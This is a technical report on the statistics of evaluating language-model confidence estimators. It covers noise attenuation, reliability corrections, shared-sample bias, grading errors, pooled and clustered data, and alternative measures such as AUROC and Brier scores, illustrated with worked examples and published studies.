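If a test set has 30 questions with eight answers each, the 240 answers aren't independent, because answers to the same question usually share a single confidence score as well as the question itself. When the confidence scores are unrelated to accuracy and the questions' success rates are spread evenly, a t-test on all 240 rows gives a significant correlation nearly 30% of the time, not 5%. Averaging the answers first, so that each question is one row, avoids this.

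### Can the shrinkage be corrected?

The textbook correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability, which is the variance of the questions' true success rates divided by the observed variance of their sampled accuracies. Researchers can estimate the true variance by subtracting the noise variance from the observed variance. To estimate the noise variance, they average a(1 − a)/(k − 1) across questions, where a is a question's sampled accuracy and k is the number of answers sampled per question.

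In the five-question example at the start of this report, the sampled accuracies have a variance of 0.093, of which about 0.019 is noise. Reliability is therefore 0.79, and the correction divides the Pearson coefficient of 0.94 by the square root of the reliability, 0.89. The result is 1.06, which exceeds the maximum possible correlation of 1.

Li and Ni show that corrected correlations beyond 1 or −1 are common when the reliability is low or poorly estimated. They correlated two measures of how hard an image is to classify, separately for each of 100 classes with about 500 images each, averaging each measure over two training runs. The textbook correction gave values beyond 1 or −1 in 70 classes, and the largest was about 24,000. They also proved that the correction's mean squared error is infinite under mild conditions, even when the correlation and the reliabilities come from separate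 runs. Both problems arise because the correction divides by an estimate that can be very close to zero.

Their alternative corrects only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then divides by cautious upper estimates of them. They simulated two measures with a reliability of 0.2 each and a true correlation of 0.4. With 20 units, the procedure made no correction in 94% of runs. With 500 units, it cut the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. At a reliability of 0.8 and 50 units, the textbook formula did as well as versions with safeguards. So with thirty questions and a few noisy answers to each, correcting is risky, and it is safer to collect more answers until the correction hardly matters.

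Another way to estimate reliability is to split the answers randomly into two halves and correlate the halves' accuracies across questions. If the halves correlate at r, the full sample has a reliability of about 2r/(1 + r), by the Spearman–Brown formula. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) applies this to human survey answers over 1,000 random splits, and notes that the formulas are only approximate for rank correlations. For differences by ideology, the two halves of the respondents correlated at 0.35, while one model's predictions correlated with a half at 0.47. The predictions can correlate better with a half than the other half does because they have no sampling noise.

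### When confidence and accuracy share the same answers

The derivation above assumed that errors in measured accuracy are unrelated to confidence, but this can easily be false for agreement-based estimators. Suppose a model answers a question ten times and its most common answer appears seven times, so its confidence is 0.7. If that answer is right, accuracy over the same ten answers is also 0.7, because both count the same seven answers. If it is wrong, accuracy is at most 0.3.

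In an extreme case, the model has a true success rate of 80% on every question and gives the same wrong answer whenever it fails. There are then no differences in true accuracy for confidence to track. But by chance the model will answer one question correctly nine times out of ten and another only six, and agreement will rise and fall with measured accuracy. The expected correlation between the two is about 0.99.

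For a milder case, let the success rates run evenly from 60% to 100% and suppose that wrong answers never repeat. Agreement over ten answers then has these expected correlations:

| Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy over the same ten answers | 1.00 |
| Accuracy over ten new answers | 0.48 |
| True success rate | 0.69 |

If generating new answers is impractical, researchers can split the existing ten answers, compute agreement from five and accuracy from the other five, and average the correlation over many random splits. This removes the sampling noise that the two measures share, but each half is noisier than the full set, so the expected correlation in this example is only 0.31. It also tests agreement over five answers, a weaker estimator than agreement over ten. The Spearman–Brown formula turns 0.31 back into 0.48 here, but only because agreement and accuracy measure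 the same thing when the most common answer is right.

That dependence remains after splitting. Both halves come from the same model answering the same question, so wherever the most common answer is right, agreement in one half and accuracy in the other estimate the same success rate. The correlation weakens when the model keeps repeating a wrong answer. If success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the correlation over many answers is close to 1 when wrong answers never repeat, but zero when every failure gives the same wrong answer, because agreement is then high at both ends of the range.

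AIME has a thousand possible answers, so wrong answers can scatter much more than on a four-option test. Agreement could correlate better with accuracy on AIME for that reason alone. It also helps to check whether agreement predicts that the majority answer is right. Ding's audit of self-consistency reports both kinds of accuracy.

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) found that using the same answers to calculate both variables had a large effect on the correlation in real data. They tested whether adding meaningless text before a question changes a model's accuracy more if the model is uncertain about that question. They measured uncertainty as a(1 − a), where a is accuracy over 20 attempts without the extra text. They also measured the change in accuracy from a, so a chance error in a affects both variables. Over 1,690 questions, the Spearman coefficient between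 uncertainty and the size of the change was 0.66 in the raw estimates, but 0.21 when they used separate attempts for the two variables.

When two scores share noise, their correlation can be too high, and the correction for attenuation raises it further. In Li and Ni's image data, the errors of two scores from the same training run correlated at 0.28. They simulated a similar case with an error correlation of 0.3, which raised the estimate by 0.15. For their own data, they took the two scores from different runs.

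### Predicting a model's expected accuracy

*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies how closely a model's confidence matches its true success rate on a question, which the paper calls expected accuracy. It calls this match capability calibration. The paper estimates expected accuracy for three open-weight models on seven datasets, using 100 answers per question to keep the standard error at or below five percentage points.

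Their estimators were asked about the question without seeing an answer. One is the model's stated probability of answering correctly. Another asks whether the model can answer the question and takes the probability of "Yes" over "No". The third is a linear probe, a simple predictor trained on the model's internal activations. These are the Spearman coefficients with expected accuracy on 90 AIME questions and the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond:

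| Model | AIME: stated | AIME: "Yes" | AIME: probe | GPQA: stated | GPQA: "Yes" | GPQA: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.33 | −0.01 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The probe was usually best for the first two models, while stated confidence was usually best for gpt-oss-20b. With 100 answers per question, attenuation from noise in measured accuracy can explain little of the difference between 0.13 and 0.72. The small number of questions is a bigger source of uncertainty. A coefficient of 0.40 on 90 questions has an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.20 to 0.57.

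Even 100 answers per question can give a noisy ranking of questions if the model gets nearly all of them right. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, gpt-oss-20b averages 96%. Yang and colleagues measured its accuracy on each question at two temperatures, which control how random the sampling is, and the two rankings had a Spearman coefficient of only 0.67. The accuracies hardly differed, with a mean squared difference of 0.0011. When most success rates are near 100%, a few chance errors are enough to reorder the questions, though some questions may really have become easier or harder.

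Yang and colleagues also tested agreement over 5, 10 and 20 answers, but reported its Brier score (the mean squared gap between confidence and accuracy) rather than a Spearman coefficient. More answers usually improved the score, but for gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, it worsened from 0.127 with five answers to 0.141 with twenty. When a model's most common answer is wrong, further sampling only measures its agreement on that wrong answer more precisely. Yang and colleagues do not state whether the answers used to measure agreement were separate from the 100 used to measure accuracy. Any overlap would make agreement appear to match accuracy slightly better than it does.

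Noise in measured accuracy lowers every estimator's expected correlation by the same factor, provided the estimators' errors are uncorrelated with that noise. The estimators keep the same order on average, but the gaps between them shrink, so the wrong one more often ranks first by chance. Yang and colleagues simulated this for Brier scores by replacing expected accuracy with the label of one random answer. For gpt-oss-20b, the best-scoring estimator changed in 12.3% of 100,000 trials on 500 mathematics problems and in 6.0% on AIME. When one estimator was far ahead, it almost always still ranked first with single labels.

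### Difficulty measured over other models

Bao and colleagues correlated one model's confidence signals with the share of other models that failed each question, and faced a similar risk of built-in correlation. Their reference group had eight models, and they left out the model under test each time. Otherwise, that model's own errors would have counted towards the difficulty that its confidence was supposed to predict.

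When the analysis included only questions the model answered correctly, so that its own errors couldn't affect the result, the average Spearman coefficient for changes of answer under rewording was still 0.42 on HARP and 0.55 on E2H-AMC, another set of contest problems.

To check the difficulty scores, they split the eight models into two groups of four and correlated the two groups' scores. The split they report in the main text gave correlations of 0.519 on HARP and 0.849 on E2H-AMC, both close to the highest from any split. Over all 35 possible splits, the correlation ranged from 0.371 to 0.528 on HARP, with a median of 0.463, and from 0.684 to 0.874 on E2H-AMC, with a median of 0.818.

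Applying the Spearman–Brown formula to the medians gives a reliability of about 0.63 for eight models on HARP and 0.90 on E2H-AMC. A perfect predictor of difficulty should therefore reach a correlation of about 0.80 on HARP and 0.95 on E2H-AMC. Over all questions, the coefficients for changes under rewording were 0.532 on HARP and 0.557 on E2H-AMC. Dividing them by these limits gives about 0.67 and 0.59, so the signal may track difficulty better on HARP despite the lower raw coefficient. This calculation is rough because the formula is approximate for ranks and the two averages cover partly different models.

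The two halves contain different models rather than repeated answers from one model, so the check shows how much the difficulty ranking depends on which models are in the group. It does not estimate the sampling noise in any single model's accuracy.

### Faulty correctness labels

Grading errors can distort measured accuracy as well as sampling noise can. Collecting more answers reduces sampling noise, but it doesn't correct a grading mistake that recurs. If the answer key is wrong on a question, a model that always solves that question will score 0% on it.

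Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out what faulty labels do to AUROC. Let u be the share of answers labeled right that really are right, and v the share labeled wrong that really are wrong. If the labeling errors are unrelated to the estimator's scores among truly right answers, and likewise among truly wrong ones, their result simplifies to

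$$\text{measured AUROC}-0.5=(u+v-1)(\text{true AUROC}-0.5)$$

When u and v are both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.66. Both move towards 0.5, but their expected order stays the same as long as u + v is above 1. On a small question set, the order can still change by chance.

If grading errors are related to an estimator's confidence scores, the ranking of estimators can change even with unlimited data. Answer length often links the two. For example, estimators that multiply token probabilities tend to give longer answers lower confidence. Some automatic graders compare the words of an answer with those of a reference answer, and mark down a long answer for its extra words even if it is correct. A long correct answer may then get both low confidence and a "wrong" label, and the low confidence is counted as a success for the estimator.

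A few such grading errors matter on a small set. Suppose 20 of 30 answers are right. One estimator gives shorter answers higher confidence and has a true AUROC of 0.50. A second estimator, unrelated to length, has a true AUROC of 0.70. If the grader wrongly marks the three longest answers as incorrect, the first estimator's measured AUROC rises to 0.68 and the second's is expected to fall to 0.65.

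Santilli and colleagues found the same kind of distortion when they tested eight estimators with seven graders, four models and four question-answering datasets. Baselines that used only answer length were competitive under graders based on word overlap or text similarity, but ranked last when a language model graded the answers. Language models also agreed best with human annotators, who checked 450 answers. Santilli and colleagues recommend them as graders but warn against using the same model for grading and for confidence, since errors in the two could then be related.

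Contest problems with numerical answers avoid most of this, because the grader only has to compare two numbers. Response length can still affect measured accuracy through the limit on output tokens. When Bao and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on E2H-AMC, 41 of its 500 responses hit the limit. The researchers recovered a valid answer from all 41, but a grader that marks cut-off responses wrong would give any length-based estimator an advantage.

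## How does the choice of questions and groups change the correlation?

Suppose a model answers 15 easy questions and 15 hard ones. It gets 14 of the easy questions and 3 of the hard ones right, and it states a confidence of 0.95 for every easy question and 0.60 for every hard one. Over all 30 questions, Pearson's coefficient between confidence and correctness is 0.74, and a permutation test gives p ≈ 0.0001. But confidence is constant within each set, so it can't be used to tell which answers in that set are right.

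An estimator can even give wrong answers higher confidence than right ones within each set and still appear to track accuracy overall. Suppose the right answers in the easy set have a confidence of 0.94 and the wrong one has 0.99, while the right answers in the hard set have 0.55 and the wrong ones 0.61. The correlation is then −1 within each set but 0.66 across all 30 questions.

### Within-group and between-group correlation

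Pooling adds up two different relationships. The between-group correlation, r<sub>B</sub>, compares the groups' average confidence with their average accuracy, weighting each group by its size. To get the within-group correlation, r<sub>W</sub>, subtract each group's averages from its own data points and correlate what is left. If B<sub>x</sub> and B<sub>y</sub> are the shares of the variance in confidence and in accuracy that lie between groups, the pooled coefficient is

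$$r=r_B\sqrt{B_xB_y}+r_W\sqrt{(1-B_x)(1-B_y)}$$

In the first example, all the variance in confidence lies between the sets (B<sub>x</sub> = 1), so the second term is zero. With only two groups, r<sub>B</sub> is 1, and B<sub>y</sub> is 0.55. The pooled correlation is therefore the square root of 0.55, or 0.74, and reflects only how much the two sets differ in difficulty. AUROC has the same problem, at 0.87 over all the answers but 0.50 within each set.

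The pooled correlation is valid if users will send the model a similar mixture of questions and apply one confidence threshold to all of them. Discarding every answer with confidence below 0.90 would raise accuracy from 57% to 93%. But discarding every answer labelled "hard set" would have exactly the same effect, so it is worth checking whether the estimator improves on the label. Someone who wants to find doubtful answers in a batch of similar questions needs the within-group correlation.

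Shuffling the accuracies only among questions in the same set tests the within-group correlation. In the first example, this shuffling never changes the coefficient, so p is 1 instead of 0.0001.

The groups can also be models, as in the medical study by Omar and colleagues, where the correlation of −0.40 mostly reflects differences between models. Eight of the twelve models were still more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. For GPT-4o, the published averages and standard deviations imply a within-model correlation of about 0.15. A hospital choosing between models could take the −0.40 as a warning against picking the most confident one, but the 0.15 is the relevant figure for a doctor reading GPT-4o's answers.

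Adding questions makes each model's averages more precise but adds no models, so it does little to make the −0.40 more precise. If the coefficient was computed from twelve points, its 95% interval runs from −0.79 to 0.23. The 1,965 questions are also 655 originals in three wordings each. Even the study's comparisons of confidence on right and wrong answers don't seem to use individual answers as data points. For GPT-4o, the reported p is .006, which is roughly what a test on five specialty averages would give. A t-test on 1,965 answers with GPT-4o's averages and standard deviations would give a p-value below one in a billion.

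### When the questions are too alike

Pooling very different questions tends to raise a correlation, and using only similar ones tends to lower it. Statisticians call the second effect range restriction. Suppose accuracy rises with confidence along a straight line, with the same scatter everywhere, and a researcher keeps only questions from part of the confidence range. If the standard deviation of confidence shrinks to a fraction u of what it was, the correlation becomes

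$$r'=\frac{ur}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

A correlation of 0.60 over the full range falls to 0.35 when the standard deviation is halved and to 0.18 when it is quartered, even though the estimator is the same. With 30 questions, the power of the usual test drops from 95% to 48% and then to 16%.

Selecting questions by difficulty can also lower the correlation, because it narrows the range of accuracy instead of the range of confidence. Contest sets and benchmarks of problems that leading models fail are already selected this way. Selection can also raise the correlation. If success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and a researcher keeps only questions below 20% or above 80%, a correlation of 0.60 rises to about 0.72. Two teams can therefore test the same estimator on the same model and get clearly different coefficients because one team dropped the questions of middling difficulty.

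Squeezing confidence scores proportionally into a narrower range leaves Pearson's coefficient unchanged, so a narrow range of numbers is not in itself range restriction. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, which reported a near-zero correlation for DeepSeek V4, is therefore wrong to argue that a model whose confidence is almost constant cannot produce a strong correlation.

Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, used four formulas to convert the average log-probability of the tokens in a model's first reasoning step into a confidence score. One formula gave all 300 problems scores between 0.802 and 0.818, while another gave them scores from 0.906 to 1. Spearman's coefficient between confidence and correctness was 0.166 for all four formulas because they rank the problems in the same order.

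The author-age results don't fit the narrow-range explanation well either. GPT-5.6 Sol had the most varied confidence of the six models, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points, but its correlation was also close to zero (−0.015). The paper points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro's correlation was −0.143 even though its standard deviation was only 5.7. A narrow range of confidence can hide a correlation when the questions cause it. If DeepSeek V4's confidence stays near 88 because the questions are all equally hard for it, a more varied set might reveal a correlation, but changing the questions won't help if its confidence is 88 whatever the question.

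### More rows than independent observations

Researchers often get more rows out of a small question set by asking each question under several prompts, or by cutting long answers into claims. These rows come in clusters, and rows in the same cluster tend to be alike. Suppose there are n rows in equal clusters of m, and confidence and correctness are in fact unrelated. Let ρ<sub>x</sub> be the correlation between the confidences of two rows in the same cluster, and ρ<sub>y</sub> the same for correctness. The coefficient then varies by chance about as much as it would with this many independent rows:

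$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho_x\rho_y}$$

Thirty questions under five prompts make 150 rows. If ρ<sub>x</sub> is 0.8 and ρ<sub>y</sub> is 0.6, those rows are equivalent to about 51 independent ones. If both are 1, the equivalent is 30, and if either is zero, it is the full 150. At least for this test, clustering therefore reduces the effective sample size only when it affects both variables.

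The author-age study has two kinds of clustering. In each session the model saw three short texts about happiness, by writers aged 17, 28 and 45, and had to match each text to its writer. It could get none, one or all three right, but not two, so the paper tests accuracy against chance using whole sessions. The correlations use individual rows, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation. Claude Fable 5's coefficient of 0.119 (p = 0.032) was calculated from 324 rows from 108 sessions.

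In the condition without background information, Claude matched all three texts in 33 sessions and one text in the other three sessions, so ρ<sub>y</sub> is about 0.47. If ρ<sub>x</sub> were 0.5 and the other conditions were similar, the 324 rows would carry as much information as about 220 independent rows, and p would be 0.08. The stronger correlations, −0.207 for Grok 4.5 and −0.273 for GPT-4o, would still be significant after a correction of this size.

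The more serious problem is that every session uses the same three texts. If GPT-4o tends to be most confident about a text that it usually gets wrong, hundreds of repetitions will produce a negative correlation with a tiny p-value. That result may be reproducible for those three texts, but it is almost no evidence of how confidence relates to accuracy on other texts.

The coefficients also pool four conditions with different instructions or background information. Claude's accuracy ranged from 69%, when it was told the texts came from a community-college biology final, to 100%, when it was told that writers adapt to their audience. If Claude's average confidence rose and fell with accuracy across the conditions, a standard deviation of about two points in those averages would be enough to produce the whole correlation of 0.12.

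### Clustered standard errors

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to allow for clusters when calculating a model's average score. The usual standard error assumes independent questions. For the clustered one, subtract the overall average from each row's score and add up these deviations within each cluster. Apart from a difference that is negligible with many rows, Miller's formula then comes to

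$$SE_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}$$

Here n is the number of rows and D<sub>c</sub> is the total for cluster c. If rows in a cluster tend to be right or wrong together, their deviations add up and the standard error grows. If the rows are unrelated, their deviations partly cancel and the result is close to the usual standard error.

Miller computed both the usual and the clustered standard error for Anthropic models. The clustered one was 3.05 times as large on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, so the 2,500 questions gave about as much information as 700 independent ones. On RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage, the ratio was 1.10. Miller also warns against calculating a standard error from all the answers when a model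 has answered each question several times.

This formula is for averages. For a correlation, one can convert confidence and accuracy to standard scores, which makes the slope of the regression line equal r, and then use regression software to compute the clustered standard error of the slope. A clustered bootstrap, which Ding's audit of self-consistency uses, resamples whole clusters instead of single rows. It is simpler and works with any coefficient. Both methods need a fair number of clusters, so neither is useful with three texts.

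### Claims from the same response

Clustering can be severe in long answers. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) estimates confidence in single claims from biographies and factual texts. The method turns each claim into short questions and asks the model these separately, without the original text. It then combines how many of the model's other responses support the claim with how far the short answers contradict what the model wrote.

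One study used 50 topics from each of two datasets, FActScore and LongFact, and generated five responses per topic. The researchers were concerned that the sample was small, so they added Pearson coefficients with 95% intervals to demonstrate statistical significance. For GPT-4o on FActScore, the coefficient was 0.378, with an interval of 0.353 to 0.402.

GPT-4o's data consist of 4,759 claims from 235 responses on the 50 topics. Fisher's formula gives the published interval only if n is the number of claims. The interval is much wider if n is the number of responses or topics.

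| What counts as one observation | n | 95% interval for r = 0.378 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | 4,759 | 0.35 to 0.40 |
| Response | 235 | 0.26 to 0.48 |
| Topic | 50 | 0.11 to 0.59 |

The right interval probably lies between the first row and the last. With about 95 claims per topic, even moderate similarity within a topic matters. If ρ<sub>x</sub> and ρ<sub>y</sub> were both 0.3, the claims would carry as much information as about 500 independent ones, and the interval would run from roughly 0.30 to 0.45.

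Fan and colleagues give an example of how claims depend on one another. Llama-3.3-70B described Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer, as an Irish architect. It then invented a firm, a landmark tower and two awards to match, so all eleven claims in the response were wrong. Three of the five responses called him an architect. Confidence is also clustered, because the method is designed to lower the confidence of later claims when an earlier one contradicts the model's short answers.

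The conclusion that confidence tracks correctness mostly holds despite this criticism. Even if every topic counted as a single observation, the method's coefficients would be significant for all six models on FActScore and for five of the six on LongFact. There is more reason to distrust the narrow intervals, especially when using them to compare methods.

A clustered bootstrap for these data should resample topics rather than responses, since five biographies of the same person repeat many of the same claims. Averaging over the claims for each topic would also remove this dependence, but it would test whether the model is more confident about people it describes more accurately, not whether it is less confident in the false claims within a biography.

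The choice of topics also affects the correlation. For every model, the coefficients were lower on LongFact (0.26 to 0.42) than on FActScore (0.38 to 0.74). LongFact covers well-known subjects, on which the models rarely contradicted themselves, while FActScore includes many obscure people. Range restriction may therefore explain part of the difference.

### Correlations across datasets and models

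Models also use phrases such as "probably" or "fairly certain", which linguists call epistemic markers, to express confidence. Two studies with similar designs tested whether models use these markers consistently. In both, most data points represent datasets or models rather than questions.

In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) define a marker's confidence as the accuracy of the answers that contain it. For each of seven models, they correlated each marker's accuracy on seven datasets with the model's overall accuracy on the same datasets, then averaged the coefficients over markers. The averages ranged from 0.61 to 0.88 across models. Although these figures draw on thousands of answers, each marker's coefficient is based on only seven data points, so it would have to exceed 0.75 to be significant on its own. Averaging over markers helps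 less than it seems to, because all the markers share the same seven overall accuracies.

Liu and colleagues treat high values here as a sign that a marker's meaning shifts with the dataset. If a model added "probably" to its answers at random, the answers containing it would be a random sample of all its answers. Their accuracy would therefore follow the overall accuracy from dataset to dataset, and with enough answers the correlation would approach 1.

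They also correlated the models' average accuracy with two measures of how consistently they use markers. The first is how much a marker's accuracy varies between datasets, relative to its mean, and the correlation was −0.88. The second is how well the ranking of markers carries over from one dataset to another, and the correlation was 0.75. They conclude that more powerful models use markers more consistently, but give no p-values. With seven models, the p-value is about 0.009 for −0.88 and about 0.05 for 0.75, and the confidence interval for 0.75 runs from just below zero to 0.96. Three of the seven models belong to the Qwen2.5 family and two are versions of GPT-4o, so the seven are not really independent. Part of the −0.88 may also come from dividing by the mean, which gives a more accurate model a lower value even if its markers vary just as much.

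Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, avoid the overlap with accuracy by defining a marker's confidence as how often 20 further responses agree with the sentences that contain it. For the 13 models they tested on 11 datasets, the average correlation between a marker's confidence and accuracy across datasets ranged from 0.07 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.70 for Qwen3-0.6B. With 11 data points, a single marker's coefficient must exceed 0.60 to be significant.

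They repeated this analysis with Spearman's coefficient and described the results as fairly consistent. They also recalculated a second correlation, between a marker's confidence and how well the model's wording matches its confidence as people would read it. This correlation changed by about 0.1 for some models, falling from 0.23 to 0.11 for Qwen3-4B and from −0.45 to −0.57 for Llama-3.3-70B. Such changes are unsurprising with 11 datasets and don't affect the main findings.

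The correlations across models are harder to accept. Liu and Cohan correlate average accuracy with four of their measures and report Pearson coefficients of −0.53, −0.44, −0.61 and 0.33, with p < 0.05. Each correlation uses one pair of values per model, or 13 data points. With 13 points, a coefficient must be at least 0.55 from zero to reach p < 0.05, and only −0.61 is. The p-value for 0.33 is about 0.27. One Spearman coefficient is printed as 0.51 where the Pearson coefficient is −0.53, probably because a minus sign is missing.

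They had counted answers without any marker as a marker of their own, and their most instructive check was to leave these answers out. With them included, the ranking of markers seemed to carry over well between datasets, with an average Spearman coefficient of 0.88 for Qwen3-32B. Excluding them lowered that coefficient to 0.27, and the coefficient fell for 11 of the 13 models. The models mostly distinguished between hedging and not hedging, and were much less consistent about the order of the hedges.

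One category can change the correlation substantially when there are few others. Suppose two datasets share five markers whose rankings have a Spearman coefficient of 0.3. Adding a sixth marker that ranks first in both datasets raises the coefficient to 0.6, although the agreement about the other five hasn't changed.

### Controlling for the length of the reasoning

Sometimes the troublesome difference between questions is a matter of degree, and the questions don't fall into groups. Harder problems tend to need longer reasoning, so an estimator may correlate with accuracy only because it reflects length. A partial correlation measures the association that remains after removing the part that length predicts in a straight line. If x is confidence, y is correctness and z is length, it is

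$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Applying the same formula to ranks instead of values gives a partial Spearman correlation. The within-group correlation described above similarly controls for group labels.

In Zhao's main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 300 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, with one chain of reasoning per problem. After each step, Zhao had the model complete the answer five times and calculated the entropy of the five answers, which is zero when they all agree. A chain counted as monotone if the entropy never rose by more than 0.01 from one step to the next. Monotone chains were right 68.8% of the time and the others 46.8% (p = 0.0005). Chain length could help explain this difference, because longer chains have more steps at which entropy could rise and were also wrong somewhat more often.

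Zhao controlled for length and difficulty with a regression that included chain length, question length and agreement among three separate attempts. Monotone chains had 2.50 times the odds of being right before the adjustment and about 2.37 times after it, so these factors explain little of the difference.

The published Spearman coefficients support the same conclusion. Monotonicity correlated with correctness at 0.200, and shorter length correlated with correctness at 0.101. The partial correlation between monotonicity and correctness, controlling for length, also depends on how strongly monotonicity and length are related, but with these two values it is at least 0.17 whatever that third correlation is. Length is too weak a predictor of correctness here to account for the result.

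The size of the effect is less certain. Three more runs with different random seeds gave gaps of 5 to 14 percentage points, all smaller than the original 22. In a run on all 1,319 GSM8K problems, the gap was 11.5 points. Overall accuracy was about 90% in that run but 63% in the first. The choice of 300 problems can't explain such a large difference, so something else about the setup must have changed.

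The correlation also depended on the dataset. The number of steps at which entropy rose had a Spearman coefficient with correctness of −0.198 on the full GSM8K and −0.381 on MATH-500, a harder set on which the model got about 39% right. The two values are much closer relative to the largest magnitude the coefficient can reach, which is 0.53 at 90% accuracy (GSM8K) and 0.85 at 39% (MATH-500). As fractions of these limits, they are 0.37 and 0.45. The comparison is rough because many chains tie at zero rises.

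Whether to control for length depends on the claim. If a long chain of reasoning is a sign that the answer may be wrong, an estimator that picks it up is useful, and the plain correlation shows how useful. But counting tokens takes almost no compute, so a paper that proposes a more compute-intensive estimator should show that it adds something to length. Controlling for length also partly protects against the length-linked grading errors described earlier. With 30 questions, adding one control variable reduces precision about as much as losing one question, but a straight-line adjustment based on so few points may remove too little or too much of the effect of length.

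## When is another measure better than a correlation?

A correlation shows how closely confidence follows accuracy across questions, but people who use the scores often need low confidence on wrong answers, or scores they can treat as probabilities. Other measures suit these uses better, and they can rank the same estimators in different orders.

### Five measures on ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions, six correctly, and then attempts each question ten more times. Three hypothetical estimators score the first answers. The checker tests the answer, for example by substituting it back into the equation. The constant estimator always gives 0.60, the model's overall accuracy. The difficulty estimator uses only the question to predict how often the model will solve it.

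| Question | First answer right? | Sampled accuracy | Checker | Constant | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
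| 9 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

AUROC and expected calibration error are familiar from the start of this report. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and the correctness label:

$$BS=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) explains that an estimator can get a calibration error near zero by always predicting the overall accuracy. In the long run, the Brier score is lowest only when the confidences match the true probabilities.

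A risk-coverage curve shows the error rate among the answers that remain when the system withholds its least confident ones. It plots this error rate against the share of answers kept, and the area under the curve is the average error rate across those shares.

| Measure | Better if | Checker | Constant | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | higher | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Area under risk-coverage curve | lower | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
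| Brier score | lower | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Calibration error, ten bins | lower | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Pearson with sampled accuracy | higher | 0.17 | undefined | 1.00 |

Each estimator is best on at least one measure. The checker is the best choice for someone who has time to review only a few answers, because it gives its four lowest scores to the four wrong answers. Its scores are far too high as probabilities, so its Brier score is worse than the constant's. Changing every score of 0.95 or more to 1 and the rest to 0 would reduce its Brier score to zero, while no rescaling can make the constant useful. But researchers have to learn a rescaling from other labelled answers, and a small question set leaves few for this purpose.

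If the system will run at a known error rate, one point on the risk-coverage curve matters more than the area under it. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) reports the share of a model's grades that a school could accept automatically while keeping accuracy above a target. In the example, if accuracy must be at least 90%, the system can keep six answers with the checker and two with the difficulty estimator. At a target of 75%, it can keep eight with either.

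The area also depends on the model's accuracy. Here the curve ends at the overall error rate of 40%, so even a perfect ranking has an area of at least 0.11. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes a version that compares the curve with random rejection and with an oracle that rejects every wrong answer first. On a scale where random rejection scores 0 and the oracle scores 1, the difficulty estimator scores 0.56.

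Correlation with sampled accuracy is the right measure when confidence is used to predict how reliably the model solves a question, for instance to decide how many attempts to run. The checker is poor at this because it grades only one answer, and a model can by chance solve a question it usually fails.

### When every standard measure looks good

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated a much larger version of this example in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, with 100,000 questions and ten answers to each. An estimator that used each question's success rate as the confidence for all ten of its answers had a calibration error of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. All three are good, although the estimator did not use the content of the answers.

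A confidence estimator that measures only question difficulty can't help choose between two answers to the same question, because both get the same score. But knowing the difficulty helps a great deal when deciding which questions to pass to a human, so it is too harsh to call such an estimator uninformative in practice, as some researchers do.

Xia and colleagues therefore propose three more measures: whether confidence stays the same when the prompt is reworded, whether it stays the same across answers with the same meaning, and whether it changes across answers with different meanings. They tested five confidence estimators on nine models. The estimator with the highest AUROC was the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is true. In one example with GPT-4o, this estimator's confidence ranged from 0.38 to 1.00 when only the wording of the prompt changed.

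These measures use absolute differences in confidence, so they depend on the scale of the scores. Platt scaling, which adjusts token probabilities with two fitted numbers, ranked in the top two on both AUROC and the Brier score, but its scores changed less than random numbers did when the meaning changed. In the published examples, it compressed the scores into a narrow range. A narrower range alone makes an estimator look steadier and less responsive, even if it still ranks the answers the same way.

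### Another measure does not add data

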